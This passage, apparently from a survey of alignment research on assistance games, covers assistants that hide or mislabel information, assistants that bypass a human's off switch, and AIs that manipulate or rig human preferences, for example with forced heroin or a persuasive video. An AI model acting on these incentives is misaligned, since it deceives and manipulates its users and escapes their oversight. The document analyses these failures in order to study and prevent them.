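**She makes mistakes.** A human has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. She is noisily rational with β = 1. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, and her average score is

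4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928

After reading the manual, she knows whether the difference is 7 or 1, and her average score is

½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.862

The summary is better because this human is careless when little is at stake. She picks the wrong setting 27% of the time if she knows the difference is only 1, but less than 2% of the time if she believes it is 4. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't take length into account.

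The advantage of interference is small, at most about 0.09 points at any level of rationality, and it can reverse. If the human is twice as erratic, so that a difference of 4 affects her choices only as much as a difference of 2 did, the manual scores higher, 3.71 to 3.52. A sufficiently erratic human provably never does worse on average with more information. Interference helps people who are fairly reliable but not perfect.

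### When the reasons disappear

Some optimal pair of policies involves no interference if the assistant has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages. In the CUDA example, the assistant would leave the list alone and tell her which versions work.

The assistant has no private information in the cluster example, so this example too has an optimal solution without interference. The human could pick the first machine to signal that she prefers GPUs and the second to signal that she prefers CPUs, whatever she thought of the machines themselves. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand. A two-way communication channel removes the need for such a code. These results assume that communicating takes no time or effort and that both sides understand the messages, and the group expects neither assumption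 to hold reliably in practice.

If the human plays optimally, the assistant also has no reason to show her the summary, because she picks the better setting after reading either document. It still has a reason to shorten the CUDA list. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can learn from what is missing. She learns less from a list with some versions removed at random than from the full list, but if the assistant always removes the incompatible versions, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which she couldn't infer from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that every POAG has an optimal solution with no interference in this sense. This reconciles their examples with Good's theorem.

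This is also why the behaviour is called "interference" and not "deception". A human who knows the assistant's policy can still work out accurate probabilities for the state of the world, though interference may leave her less certain. If the four possible pairs of machines in the cluster example are equally likely, she knows that half of the GPU labels she sees are false. Even so, she does best to choose the label she prefers.

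This defence works only if she knows the policy, or at least has accurate probabilities for what it might be. Few people know their assistant's policy, and the assistant would be deliberately misleading any user who took the label at face value. She might not mind, since the assistant does it for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them.

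### How much to hide

The group also simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product has two attributes between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only the first attribute. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can hide any product from her. Hiding a product conveys some of the assistant's knowledge to her, but also wastes some of her own. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

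When the human chose almost at random, the assistant got the best results by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself, even when it knew less than she did. With a more rational human, hiding too many products lowered the average score. If the assistant had no private observations, every hidden product lowered the score. Hiding products helped more when the assistant could see more.

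The trade-off is easiest to see in the extreme case of a perfectly consistent human and an assistant that sees the second attribute of all five products. It hides the products with the lowest second attributes, and she picks the highest first attribute among the rest. The average scores are:

| Products hidden | Second attribute | First attribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
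| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell her all the second attributes, she would pick the best product and get an average of 1.48, so hiding products is a poor substitute for giving her that information.

### Off switches and private information

Unequal knowledge also weakens the argument that an uncertain robot will let people switch it off. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption but still models the human as perfectly rational and sharing the robot's payoff.

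In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
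| She has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always waits for her decision. If she has 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. If she has 2.0, running it is worth 2, so she lets the assistant proceed. The average payoff is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs the code for 1.0 at once and waits only when it has the code for 2.0. Running the 1.0 code without asking yields 3 or −1. When the assistant waits, the human stops it if she has 1.0, which yields 0, and otherwise lets it run, which yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies is optimal, so the best assistant for a perfectly rational human bypasses her half the time.

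The assistant loses nothing by always waiting for the human if she knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Full communication can produce either situation. If the assistant tells her which code it has, it can leave every decision to her, and if she tells it which version she has, it can make every decision alone. Either way, the code runs only when it works, and the average payoff is 2.

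It might seem to follow that designers could make an assistant more deferential by giving the human more information. This can backfire. In a variant of the example, the versions are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and there are two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of her version, the assistant does best to wait whichever code it has, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, always waiting raises the average to 7/6, but the assistant can now get 4/3 by running code A immediately and waiting only with code B.

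When the assistant waits, the human can infer that it has code B, so she knows to stop it if she has version 1.0 and to let it proceed if she has 1.1. This signal is useful only if the assistant doesn't also wait when it has code A. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send messages can also make it wait less often. In some games, an assistant that always waits will hardly ever wait once it can send one more kind of message.

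These effects also occur when the human ignores what the assistant's waiting implies, which is probably more realistic than assuming she reads so much into its behaviour. Giving such a human more information can even lower the average payoff, so an assistant that controlled what she saw might have a reason to withhold information from her.

Bypassing the human raises her payoff in all these games, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that a payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about. An assistant with a mistaken reward function would also bypass her based on facts she couldn't check. The examples prove only that such cases exist, in a single round with free feedback, and how common they are in practice is an open question.

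Nayebi developed his ranked objectives for an adapted version of this game, in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world and the assistant can send a message before it moves. His agent ranks waiting above doing the task, so it gives up the advantage of acting alone. In the file example, an assistant that always waited in silence would earn 1 instead of 7/4. If it first told the human which code it had, waiting would earn 2.

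## What happens if the robot can change what the human wants?

In all the games described above, the human's preferences stay the same, even when the robot misreads them. Armstrong (2017), in *When the AI closes a door, it opens a window*, gives a small example in which they change. A person is in a room with an AI, and the window is closed. She values a closed window at 2 and an open one at 1. The AI can suggest that she open the window or keep it shut. It can also suggest that she watch a video about mountain climbing, which will make her long for fresh air, or look up the local pollution figures, which will give her an irrational fright.

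| The AI suggests | Window ends up | Value by her final preferences | Value by her first preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the window | Open | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping it shut | Closed | 2 | 2 |
| The mountain video | Open | 4 | 1 |
| The pollution figures | Closed | 3 | 2 |

If an AI scores each outcome by the preferences she will have at that point, it will suggest the video. It only needs to expect that the video will raise the value she places on an open window to about 4. She has lost 1 by her original preferences, since she could have had a closed window worth 2. Asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal the loss, because she sincerely approves of the open window after the video, just as she would have approved of a closed one after reading about the pollution.

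Armstrong tried variants of this example on other researchers, including Hadfield-Menell and Jan Leike, and found that they tended not to see a major problem. As he understood it, the main objection was that an AI looking for the true value of an open window should notice that the video interferes with the evidence. He replied that this assumes the AI already knows what stayed the same. A world in which she has watched the video differs in countless small ways from one in which she hasn't, and the AI has to learn which differences matter. It doesn't know in advance that an open window after the video is the same good as an open window without it.

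The AI therefore needs a theory of how her behaviour relates to her preferences. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, all four values in the third column are correct and nothing it does counts as manipulation. If it assumes that the video and the pollution figures distort her judgement, an open window is still worth 1 after the video. It could also assume that her behaviour is so biased that she has preferred an open window all along. Armstrong wants the AI to adopt the theory that the video distorts her judgement. But he thinks all these theories are false, because people don't have a complete reward function for an AI to discover, so more investigation might only confuse it.

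Uncertainty between the first two theories doesn't solve the problem. Let q be the robot's probability that her new preferences are genuine. Its options are then worth:

- suggest the video: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q
- suggest the pollution figures: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q
- suggest keeping the window shut: 2

If q is above one-half, the robot does best to suggest the video. If q is lower but not zero, it does best to frighten her about the pollution, since it might gain a point and can't lose one. It leaves her alone only if q is zero or if the reward function penalizes the fright itself. This robot obeys all the rules of CIRL. θ has two possible values, one for each theory, and nothing the robot does can change which theory is true.

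Armstrong's own solution would rely on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. If the woman knew all the facts, she would presumably say that the video made no difference to the value of an open window. Armstrong doubts that a CIRL robot would infer this from her ordinary decisions, and wants to see examples or proofs before trusting it to do so. He admits that his solution is not properly defined.

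### A first move that switches her goal

Armstrong later put the problem into the notation of a CIRL game in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. The game starts in a fixed state in which nothing earns any reward and neither player's action affects what comes next. The robot has no private information to convey, so its first action would normally be irrelevant. But one of its possible actions, a′, is manipulative. It could be a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the robot takes a′, the human will follow the best policy for some other parameter, θ′. Otherwise she will follow the best policy for her own θ. If I′ is 1 when the robot takes a′ and 0 when it doesn't, her policy as a whole is

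π = I′π_θ′ + (1 − I′)π_θ

Suppose the robot can predict all this but doesn't know θ or θ′. It has to decide what such a person wants.

The robot could conclude that the human is partly irrational. But it can't determine from her policy alone which part is irrational, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, so it would need extra assumptions. Its makers can't simply tell it to disregard whatever she does after being manipulated, because a robot that could recognise its own manipulative actions wouldn't have the problem.

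The robot could instead assume that the human wants what θ′ describes if it takes a′ and what θ describes if it doesn't. In general, no single parameter of the original game fits this description, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions, while I′ depends on what the robot did at the start. The robot then in effect chooses her reward function with its first move, and it will take a′ if it expects θ′ to be easier to satisfy.

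Armstrong also considers letting the reward depend on the complete history of the game, h. One parameter, θ″, can then cover both cases:

R(h; θ″) = I′R(h; θ′) + (1 − I′)R(h; θ)

He calls this a compound reward. At breakfast, it might be "coffee, unless the robot has given her a month of free tea, in which case tea". The robot can then regard its owner as a rational person who has known θ″ all along. Since θ″ is fixed, the robot technically can't bias what it learns about it.

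Armstrong has three objections to this. One is that it is false, since the human knows θ and not θ″.

Another problem is that the robot still chooses the human's preferences in practice. If it can again make one pot of coffee or three of tea, giving her free tea for a month so that she comes to prefer it raises the robot's score from 1 to 3. The robot has the same motive as one that openly picks the easier reward function.

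He also objects that her behaviour leaves the two halves of the compound reward on no common scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which policy is best. Her policy therefore fits every reward function of the form

I′(a′R(h; θ′) + b′) + (1 − I′)(aR(h; θ) + b)

where the multipliers a and a′ are positive (this a′ is a number, not the manipulative action). If a pot of tea after the month of free tea is worth only 0.3, three pots are worth 0.9, and the robot does better to leave her taste alone and make coffee. She would behave in exactly the same way in both cases. Whether the robot manipulates her depends on its prior, and watching her can't correct a bad one.

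Designers might use this by choosing the numbers so that the two halves are worth about the same, which would remove the robot's motive to switch her from one to the other. But they would need a way to tell compound rewards from simple ones. Armstrong compares this problem to a puzzle about the invented colours "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue after it, and "bleen", which means the reverse. Someone who grew up with these words could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, so nobody can tell from the definitions alone which colours are the natural ones. Similarly, a constant taste for coffee is a mixture of two compound tastes, one for coffee unless there has been free tea and another for coffee only if there has.

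A prior that favours simple reward functions might help, but it could also make matters worse. A robot that forcibly injects someone with heroin could model that person as a being that approximately maximises opioid receptor stimulation, which is much simpler than a real human.

The human also makes a first move, which she could use to tell the robot that she would rather keep θ. This would work only if she knew that the robot might manipulate her and if a single action could convey her answer.

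### Would a Bayesian robot do this?

Researchers had already argued about whether a CIRL robot would have any such motive. Armstrong (2016) claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that it would. If the robot modelled the human as perfectly rational and could predict and manipulate her, it would force her to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. Giving the robot many models of human error wouldn't help, because it would have the same motive to manipulate which model it came to believe.

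In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved this way. Armstrong described a delivery robot with the same flaw as his cake-or-death agent. Whichever address the person names is correct by definition, and going to the office takes more energy than going to the person's home, so the robot will make the person say "home" if it can. Christiano found this model very strange and thought it far more natural to assume that the person's words depend on a preference, and that the robot can affect only the words.

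Christiano argued that even a bad model wouldn't lead to manipulation. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that anyone who says they like death really does, and suppose the robot could easily make someone say it. If the robot recognises that its own action produced the statement, it won't treat the statement as evidence of what the person likes, and if it doesn't recognise this, it has no reason to take the action. He thought a learner would be manipulative only if the designers wrote the rule for updating by hand instead of deriving it from a model, or used a model in which the robot's actions cause the person's preferences. He didn't think anyone would do either.

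Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, made the same point with numbers. A robot gives a probability of 40% that a person likes heroin. Giving the person heroin is worth 5 if so and −5 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. Either way, the person will then say whether they like heroin, and the robot expects the answer to be true 80% of the time. Giving heroin has an expected value of

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

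The robot expects to learn just as much by withholding heroin as by giving it, so it withholds the drug. Someone given heroin would probably say they liked it, but this robot doesn't predict that.

Armstrong replied that his robot does foresee it. Taylor then tried to reconstruct what he had in mind as a robot with two models. One is accurate and predicts what the person will say. The other contains the 40% and 80% figures and interprets the answer. Suppose the accurate model predicts that anyone who has been given heroin will say they like it. The other model will respond to that answer by raising the probability that the person likes heroin to

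(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

Giving heroin now appears to be worth about 2.3, so the robot gives it. Taylor objected that this contradicts the literature on CIRL and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended such a design. Christiano couldn't see what the second model was for. If the model that interprets people is bad, the robot will do badly anyway.

In Armstrong's example, the robot assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and it knows that a person will ask for more heroin after a forced dose but not otherwise. This behavior is consistent with a person who likes heroin only when someone forces it on them. The liking could even depend on some unrelated event that happens only when the robot uses force. This is an early version of the compound reward. Armstrong also imagined someone told at gunpoint to report being maximally happy. A robot with a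 sensible model of people would conclude that the person is lying, but a robot that assumes people are rational and reliable would conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

These examples escape Christiano's dilemma, because the robot understands the effect of its action and still takes the person's response as a sign of what they want. But they don't quite show that the robot would use force. Asking for a second dose shows that, after the first dose, the person prefers more heroin to no more, but not whether they prefer a forced dose to being left alone. The robot would have to get that comparison from its prior, which could make the forced dose worth 5 or −50. So a consistent Bayesian robot might force heroin on someone, but Bayesian learning itself gives it no reason to.

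Another reason Armstrong looked beyond Bayesian methods was that he had not seen a decent one proposed. He thought most proposals for value learning let the robot's actions affect the values it was learning about. He also repeated that the martingale property was too weak a safeguard, citing Taylor's example of an AI that forces someone to answer a question at random, which on average favours neither answer.

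Christiano partly agreed. He thought it was very difficult to specify how people's behaviour depends on their preferences, and doubted that anyone would manage it. But he saw this as a separate, more direct criticism of inverse reinforcement learning that applied equally to Armstrong's own proposals. Another commenter said that Hadfield-Menell knew of the difficulty and planned to have the robot estimate people's rewards and psychology together.

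### Estimators and actors

The argument resumed in 2020, when Armstrong wrote in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that the prior matters much less than the rule for updating it, which he called a bridging law. CIRL's bridging law is that the human knows her true reward function and is rational or noisily rational. Armstrong claimed that under this law, the optimal policy could be to drug her with heroin, or to perform brain surgery on her if the law doesn't specify who "the human" is. A more accurate law would be that she has an imperfect impression of her reward function and is biased, but this is useless until someone spells out how.

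Rohin Shah, who was preparing a paper on assistance games, had encountered a similar problem in a discussion of Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. In Shah's example, a robot can give someone heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, it will hear "no" and conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under both reward functions. But the robot scores each action by the reward function it would infer afterwards, so giving heroin scores 5, asking scores 1, and it gives the heroin. Shah found it odd that the robot knows in advance how its action will change its mind.

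In 2020 Shah traced this behaviour to a design with two parts. An estimator updates its beliefs about the reward by Bayes' rule, assuming that the human is noisily rational, and then scores everything that has happened. An actor with an accurate model of the world tries to maximise that score. Shah agreed that the actor's best policy is to mislead the estimator into believing that the human loves heroin. This design is much like Taylor's pair of models, and it is less far-fetched than she and Christiano had suggested because, as Shah pointed out, a neural network trained in the real world could be such an actor.

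CIRL has no such division between actor and estimator. Shah imagined designers who solve a game with a noisily rational human and then use the resulting robot in the real world. The robot might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, misread the reaction and give them more, but it would not give the first dose in order to produce that reaction. This difference affects how often the mistake happens. A separate actor searches for whatever way of misleading the estimator brings the most reward, while the CIRL robot makes the mistake only if the experiment looks worthwhile in advance, which it never does with Taylor's numbers.

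Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the reasoning Armstrong feared was more typical of inverse reinforcement learning than of CIRL. To an outside observer, a person who asks for more heroin may look like someone who wants it. In CIRL, she is also a player who knows her reward function and is trying to help the robot maximise it. If a second dose would really maximise her reward, she would try to tell the robot so.

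Armstrong responded to both in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He accepted that CIRL is slightly safer, because the human can say "don't give me heroin". But he argued that a sufficiently intelligent robot could predict what she would say in any situation, so it would learn nothing from hearing it. The robot would also discover that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would rather avoid, and it would discover this long before it had asked her about all of them. It could then push her into endorsing one it had never asked about.

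He also denied that manipulation requires a split between the robot's estimator and its actor. Suppose both have the information that a person refuses heroin before the first dose and asks for it afterwards. Both can then use the same compound reward, under which forcing the first dose is the best policy, without either giving the other false information. As in 2016, this works only if the prior ranks the forced dose above leaving the person alone.

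Compound rewards can also be reasonable. An operation may be good for a patient only if she consents to it, so a robot with the correct reward function has an incentive to obtain her consent. The difficulty is defining which means of persuasion are acceptable. Similarly, people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. Shah had argued that the human in a single CIRL game can't go from not wanting heroin to wanting it, because her reward function is fixed. Armstrong replied that a fixed reward function can describe a person whose wants depend on what has happened to her, so fixing it rules out very little.

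Shah agreed with much of this. He had claimed only that a robot following an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig its learning, as judged by that game's own prior. He had not claimed that the game makes a robot safe, and he accepted that a bad prior or updating rule could lead to bad behaviour. Armstrong said in a note added to his post that he had misunderstood. Their claims are compatible, because a robot can satisfy Shah's result and still drug someone if its prior implies that drugged people are better off.

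Armstrong's last example is a change that most people would welcome. Someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries and truthfully says she wouldn't enjoy them, but an AI knows that they would become her favourite food after a few tries. It seems fine for the AI to talk her into trying some, though it wouldn't be if they were heroin. But an AI that prevented every change in her preferences would never let her learn anything about her own tastes. For a very powerful AI, persuading her and forcing her might be almost the same thing, unless its makers built in their own judgement of the difference. Shah replied that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge.

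## How can one tell whether a learning process can be manipulated?

Armstrong and Shah's dispute depended on whether a robot can "rig" its own learning, and a paper from the same year defines that word precisely. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that, like Armstrong's cake-or-death agent, learn a reward function while already acting on it. The paper defines two properties that limit an agent's power to steer this learning, unriggability and the stronger uninfluenceability.

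In this model, the agent takes n actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record h = a₁o₁…aₙoₙ is called a history, and a reward function R assigns a score to every complete history. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation, given everything that came before it. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior ξ over the possibilities. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions:

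P(R | h, ρ)

Some rules that fit this definition hardly count as learning. For example, an agent could write "tea" on a piece of paper and then treat the paper as its instructions.

### Asking a parent

The paper's main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, and if it is "doctor", R_D. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the child will score 10 under R_B and only 1 under R_D. In BD, one of four possible environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

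The rule stays the same throughout, but whether the child can manipulate it depends on the prior:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, with even odds | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Certainly BD | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

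A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there has to be some η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, so that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

On the right-hand side, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A child who knows that the parents agree can easily meet this condition, because banking is right in BB, medicine is right in DD, and either parent's answer reveals which environment the child is in.

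Unriggability is a condition on averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might hold after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

The process is unriggable if, after any partial history h_m, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy π the agent could follow:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) e(h) does not depend on π

With all four environments equally likely, the child expects (R_B + R_D)/2 from asking either parent, so the process is unriggable. But no η fits it. If the mother says "banker", the environment could be BB or BD, and the child is certain of R_B, so R_B must be the right function in both. If the father says "doctor", the environment could be BD or DD, and the child is certain of R_D, so R_D must be the right function in both. These requirements contradict each other in BD, where the child's career depends on which parent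 the child asks.

When the child is sure of BD, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career, and the child asks the mother. Such a rule can look like ordinary Bayesian learning. As Armstrong notes in the comments on *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, even the cake-or-death agent seems to have a prior and to update it, yet its learning is riggable.

A sensible learning rule can be open to manipulation when a cruder one is not. In *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), which introduces the paper to a wider audience, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it has to pick a guard at random and accept the answer, it will be misled half the time, but it can't control what it learns. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest, and accept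 that guard's answer only once it was certain. This AI can stop its inquiry just short of certainty if it expects an inconvenient answer. It could also take control of the honest guard during the inquiry.

### What follows from the definitions

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof resembles the martingale argument for CIRL. If η exists, the probability that the agent expects to end up assigning to R is

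Σ_μ P(μ | h_m, ξ) P(R | η, μ)

and π appears nowhere in it.

An agent can still behave strangely when its learning process is unriggable. Suppose an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its colour. If the coin lands heads, it plays white and gets a point if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and gets a point if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions while leaving the colours alone. The learning process is unriggable because each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps them. But the agent does best to swap them, which completely reverses its goal, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

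Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. Each observation has the same probability under both processes, and the agent has the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal.

Armstrong explains the converse with a ghost story in *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021). A ghost has already decided what the child should become, and it possesses whichever parent the child asks. Because the child asks only one question, the child cannot tell this house from one in which all four environments are equally likely. But in the haunted house, the child is learning a fact, which is the ghost's opinion.

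This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because a similar story fits the chess example. Some hidden fact could determine in advance which colour the agent should support, with the coin always landing to suit whatever the agent has just done. The agent would then be learning about a fact outside its control, but it would still lose on purpose. Armstrong acknowledges that the larger set may need to include "impossible" environments. The equivalent process may also involve reward functions that nobody proposed. For example, the paper's construction for the two parents keeps the four environments and makes 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D the correct reward function in BB, so a child whose parents both recommended banking would lose points for succeeding as a doctor.

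A process that is unriggable but influenceable is also fragile. Suppose the child thinks all four environments are equally likely, then finds the mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say "banker". The father's answer is still a coin toss. Asking him is worth 5.5 on average, but asking her is now worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

so the child can push the outcome towards banking. If the child had found the ghost's diary instead, the chance of hearing "banker" would have risen equally for both parents. Strictly speaking, a process that allows for the first discovery was never unriggable, because the condition has to hold after every partial history. An earlier post by Armstrong, *Uninfluenceable agents* (2017), accordingly describes uninfluenceable learning as learning that stays unriggable given all the background information about the universe. This is close to the strict rule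 he had considered in 2015, which had to hold conditional on every fact.

### Losing under every reward function

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child is sure of BD, and asking the mother now costs one point under both reward functions. The scores are:

| | Under R_B | Under R_D |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
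| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father earns one more point than asking the mother, whichever career is right. But the child will hold R_B after asking the mother, for a reward of 9, and R_D after asking the father, for a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that an agent optimising an unriggable process never does it.

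A riggable process doesn't always lead the best policy to sacrifice reward with certainty. Without the one-point penalty, the child gives up nothing by asking the mother. But by the paper's Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if one could relabel its reward functions so that the best policy does make such a sacrifice. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another, and each mixture of reward functions with the same mixture of the replacements, without changing how the choice among them depends on the history.

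The proof shows how to choose the labels. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. Call the actions a and a′, and the averages R₁ and R₂. The new labels give these scores, with 0 for every history that includes neither action at that point:

| | Under R₁ | Under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Take a, which leads to R₁ | 1 | −1 |
| Take a′, which leads to R₂ | 2 | 0 |

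The agent compares 1 with 0 and chooses a, although a′ scores one point higher under both functions. Whether a riggable agent harms itself in this way therefore depends on which reward functions its designers chose.

One can't detect rigging by looking only at what the agent maximises. An agent with learning process ρ acts to maximise

R^ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

which is itself a single fixed function of the history. An agent with no learning process at all, whose makers had simply given it R^ρ, would behave in the same way. To tell whether a process is riggable, one has to examine the learning rule together with the prior and check whether the expected reward function varies with the policy.

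### Pointless questions and avoided ones

The researchers also trained agents on a version of the career example. The agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of where it starts, and the mother is two squares east. Some money, worth 10 under R_B, is just north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is just south. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. The first parent the agent visits tells it which career is correct, and until then it gives each career a probability of 50%. An episode ends when the agent takes either object, walks into a wall or has made ten moves.

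In each setting, they compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which follows whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. They treated her answer as the correct one. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. The researchers ran every setting 1,000 times, and the agents learned to do the following:

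| Prior over the parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its score | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly BD | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Certainly DD | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
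| BB or DD, with even odds | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the agent can predict that the mother will say "banker", but its rule gives R_B full weight only if she actually says it. It therefore makes four extra moves to visit her and hear an answer it already knows. Going straight for the money would have been better under both reward functions.

The second setting reproduces Armstrong's cake-or-death problem. Both parents will say "doctor", so if the agent asks either of them, it can get a reward of at most 0.7. If it asks nobody, it can take the money and expect a reward of 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the move. Under the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing, so the agent's actual reward is -0.1.

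The third setting shows the harm an unriggable process can do. The agent has no motive to favour either answer, so it asks the nearer parent, the father. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, it scores 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it makes three moves and collects the wrong object, scoring −0.3. Its overall average is 2.45.

These results illustrate the definitions but give little evidence of how common the problems are. The state space had only 36 combinations of location and belief. The researchers built the counterfactual agent to follow the mother and scored both agents by her answers. If they had treated the father's answers as correct, the standard agent in the third setting would have earned its full 5.2. The second setting is more informative because the parents agree there, so the agent is wrong by either parent's standard.

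### Learning what the human would have said

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general repair. Designers choose a default policy π that they trust, such as asking the mother or doing nothing. The agent then learns the reward function that the original process would have produced if it had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

Only the environment and the default policy appear on the right, so the new process is uninfluenceable whatever the original was like.

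Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what was written. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. To fix this, the instruction can refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message inside, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been there otherwise.

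The tea-making robot could use the same fix. It would aim for the drink its owner would have named if it had asked only "Coffee or tea?", rather than the drink she actually names. Getting her to say "tea" with a leading question would then not increase its reward.

The paper also describes a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to each reward function so that the averages are equal. Suppose a robot will serve coffee if it asks nothing, but if it asks, its owner is equally likely to answer "coffee" or "tea". If not asking is the default, the corrected robot values coffee at 1.5 times its normal worth and tea at −0.5 times after hearing "coffee", and values each at half after hearing "tea". On average this equals the original reward for coffee, so the process is unriggable. However, the robot is then indifferent between coffee and tea even when its owner has asked for tea.

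Counterfactual learning avoids such odd mixtures, but the choice of default policy becomes very important because it determines which answers count as correct. Designers also have to define the terms they use. If an agent is supposed to ask a parent, for example, they have to specify what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and the paper leaves this problem unsolved.

The repair also makes the agent harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Suppose the breakfast robot follows the instructions its owner would have given if she had never turned it on. It burns the coffee, and she tells it to use less heat. She would never have said this if the robot had stayed off, so the robot has no reason to treat it as an instruction. The researchers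 suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

A related method replaces one variable in the agent's calculations with the value it would have had without the agent's influence. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman discuss its limits in *Counterfactual control incentives*. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive swords, so that the new players will overrate the swords and buy them. The game's designers could make the matching algorithm predict purchases from each player's original opinion of the swords. This removes the incentive to change that opinion, provided the opinion is independent of everything else the match teaches the player. If it is correlated with the player's knowledge of the game, for example, the algorithm can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the opinion directly.

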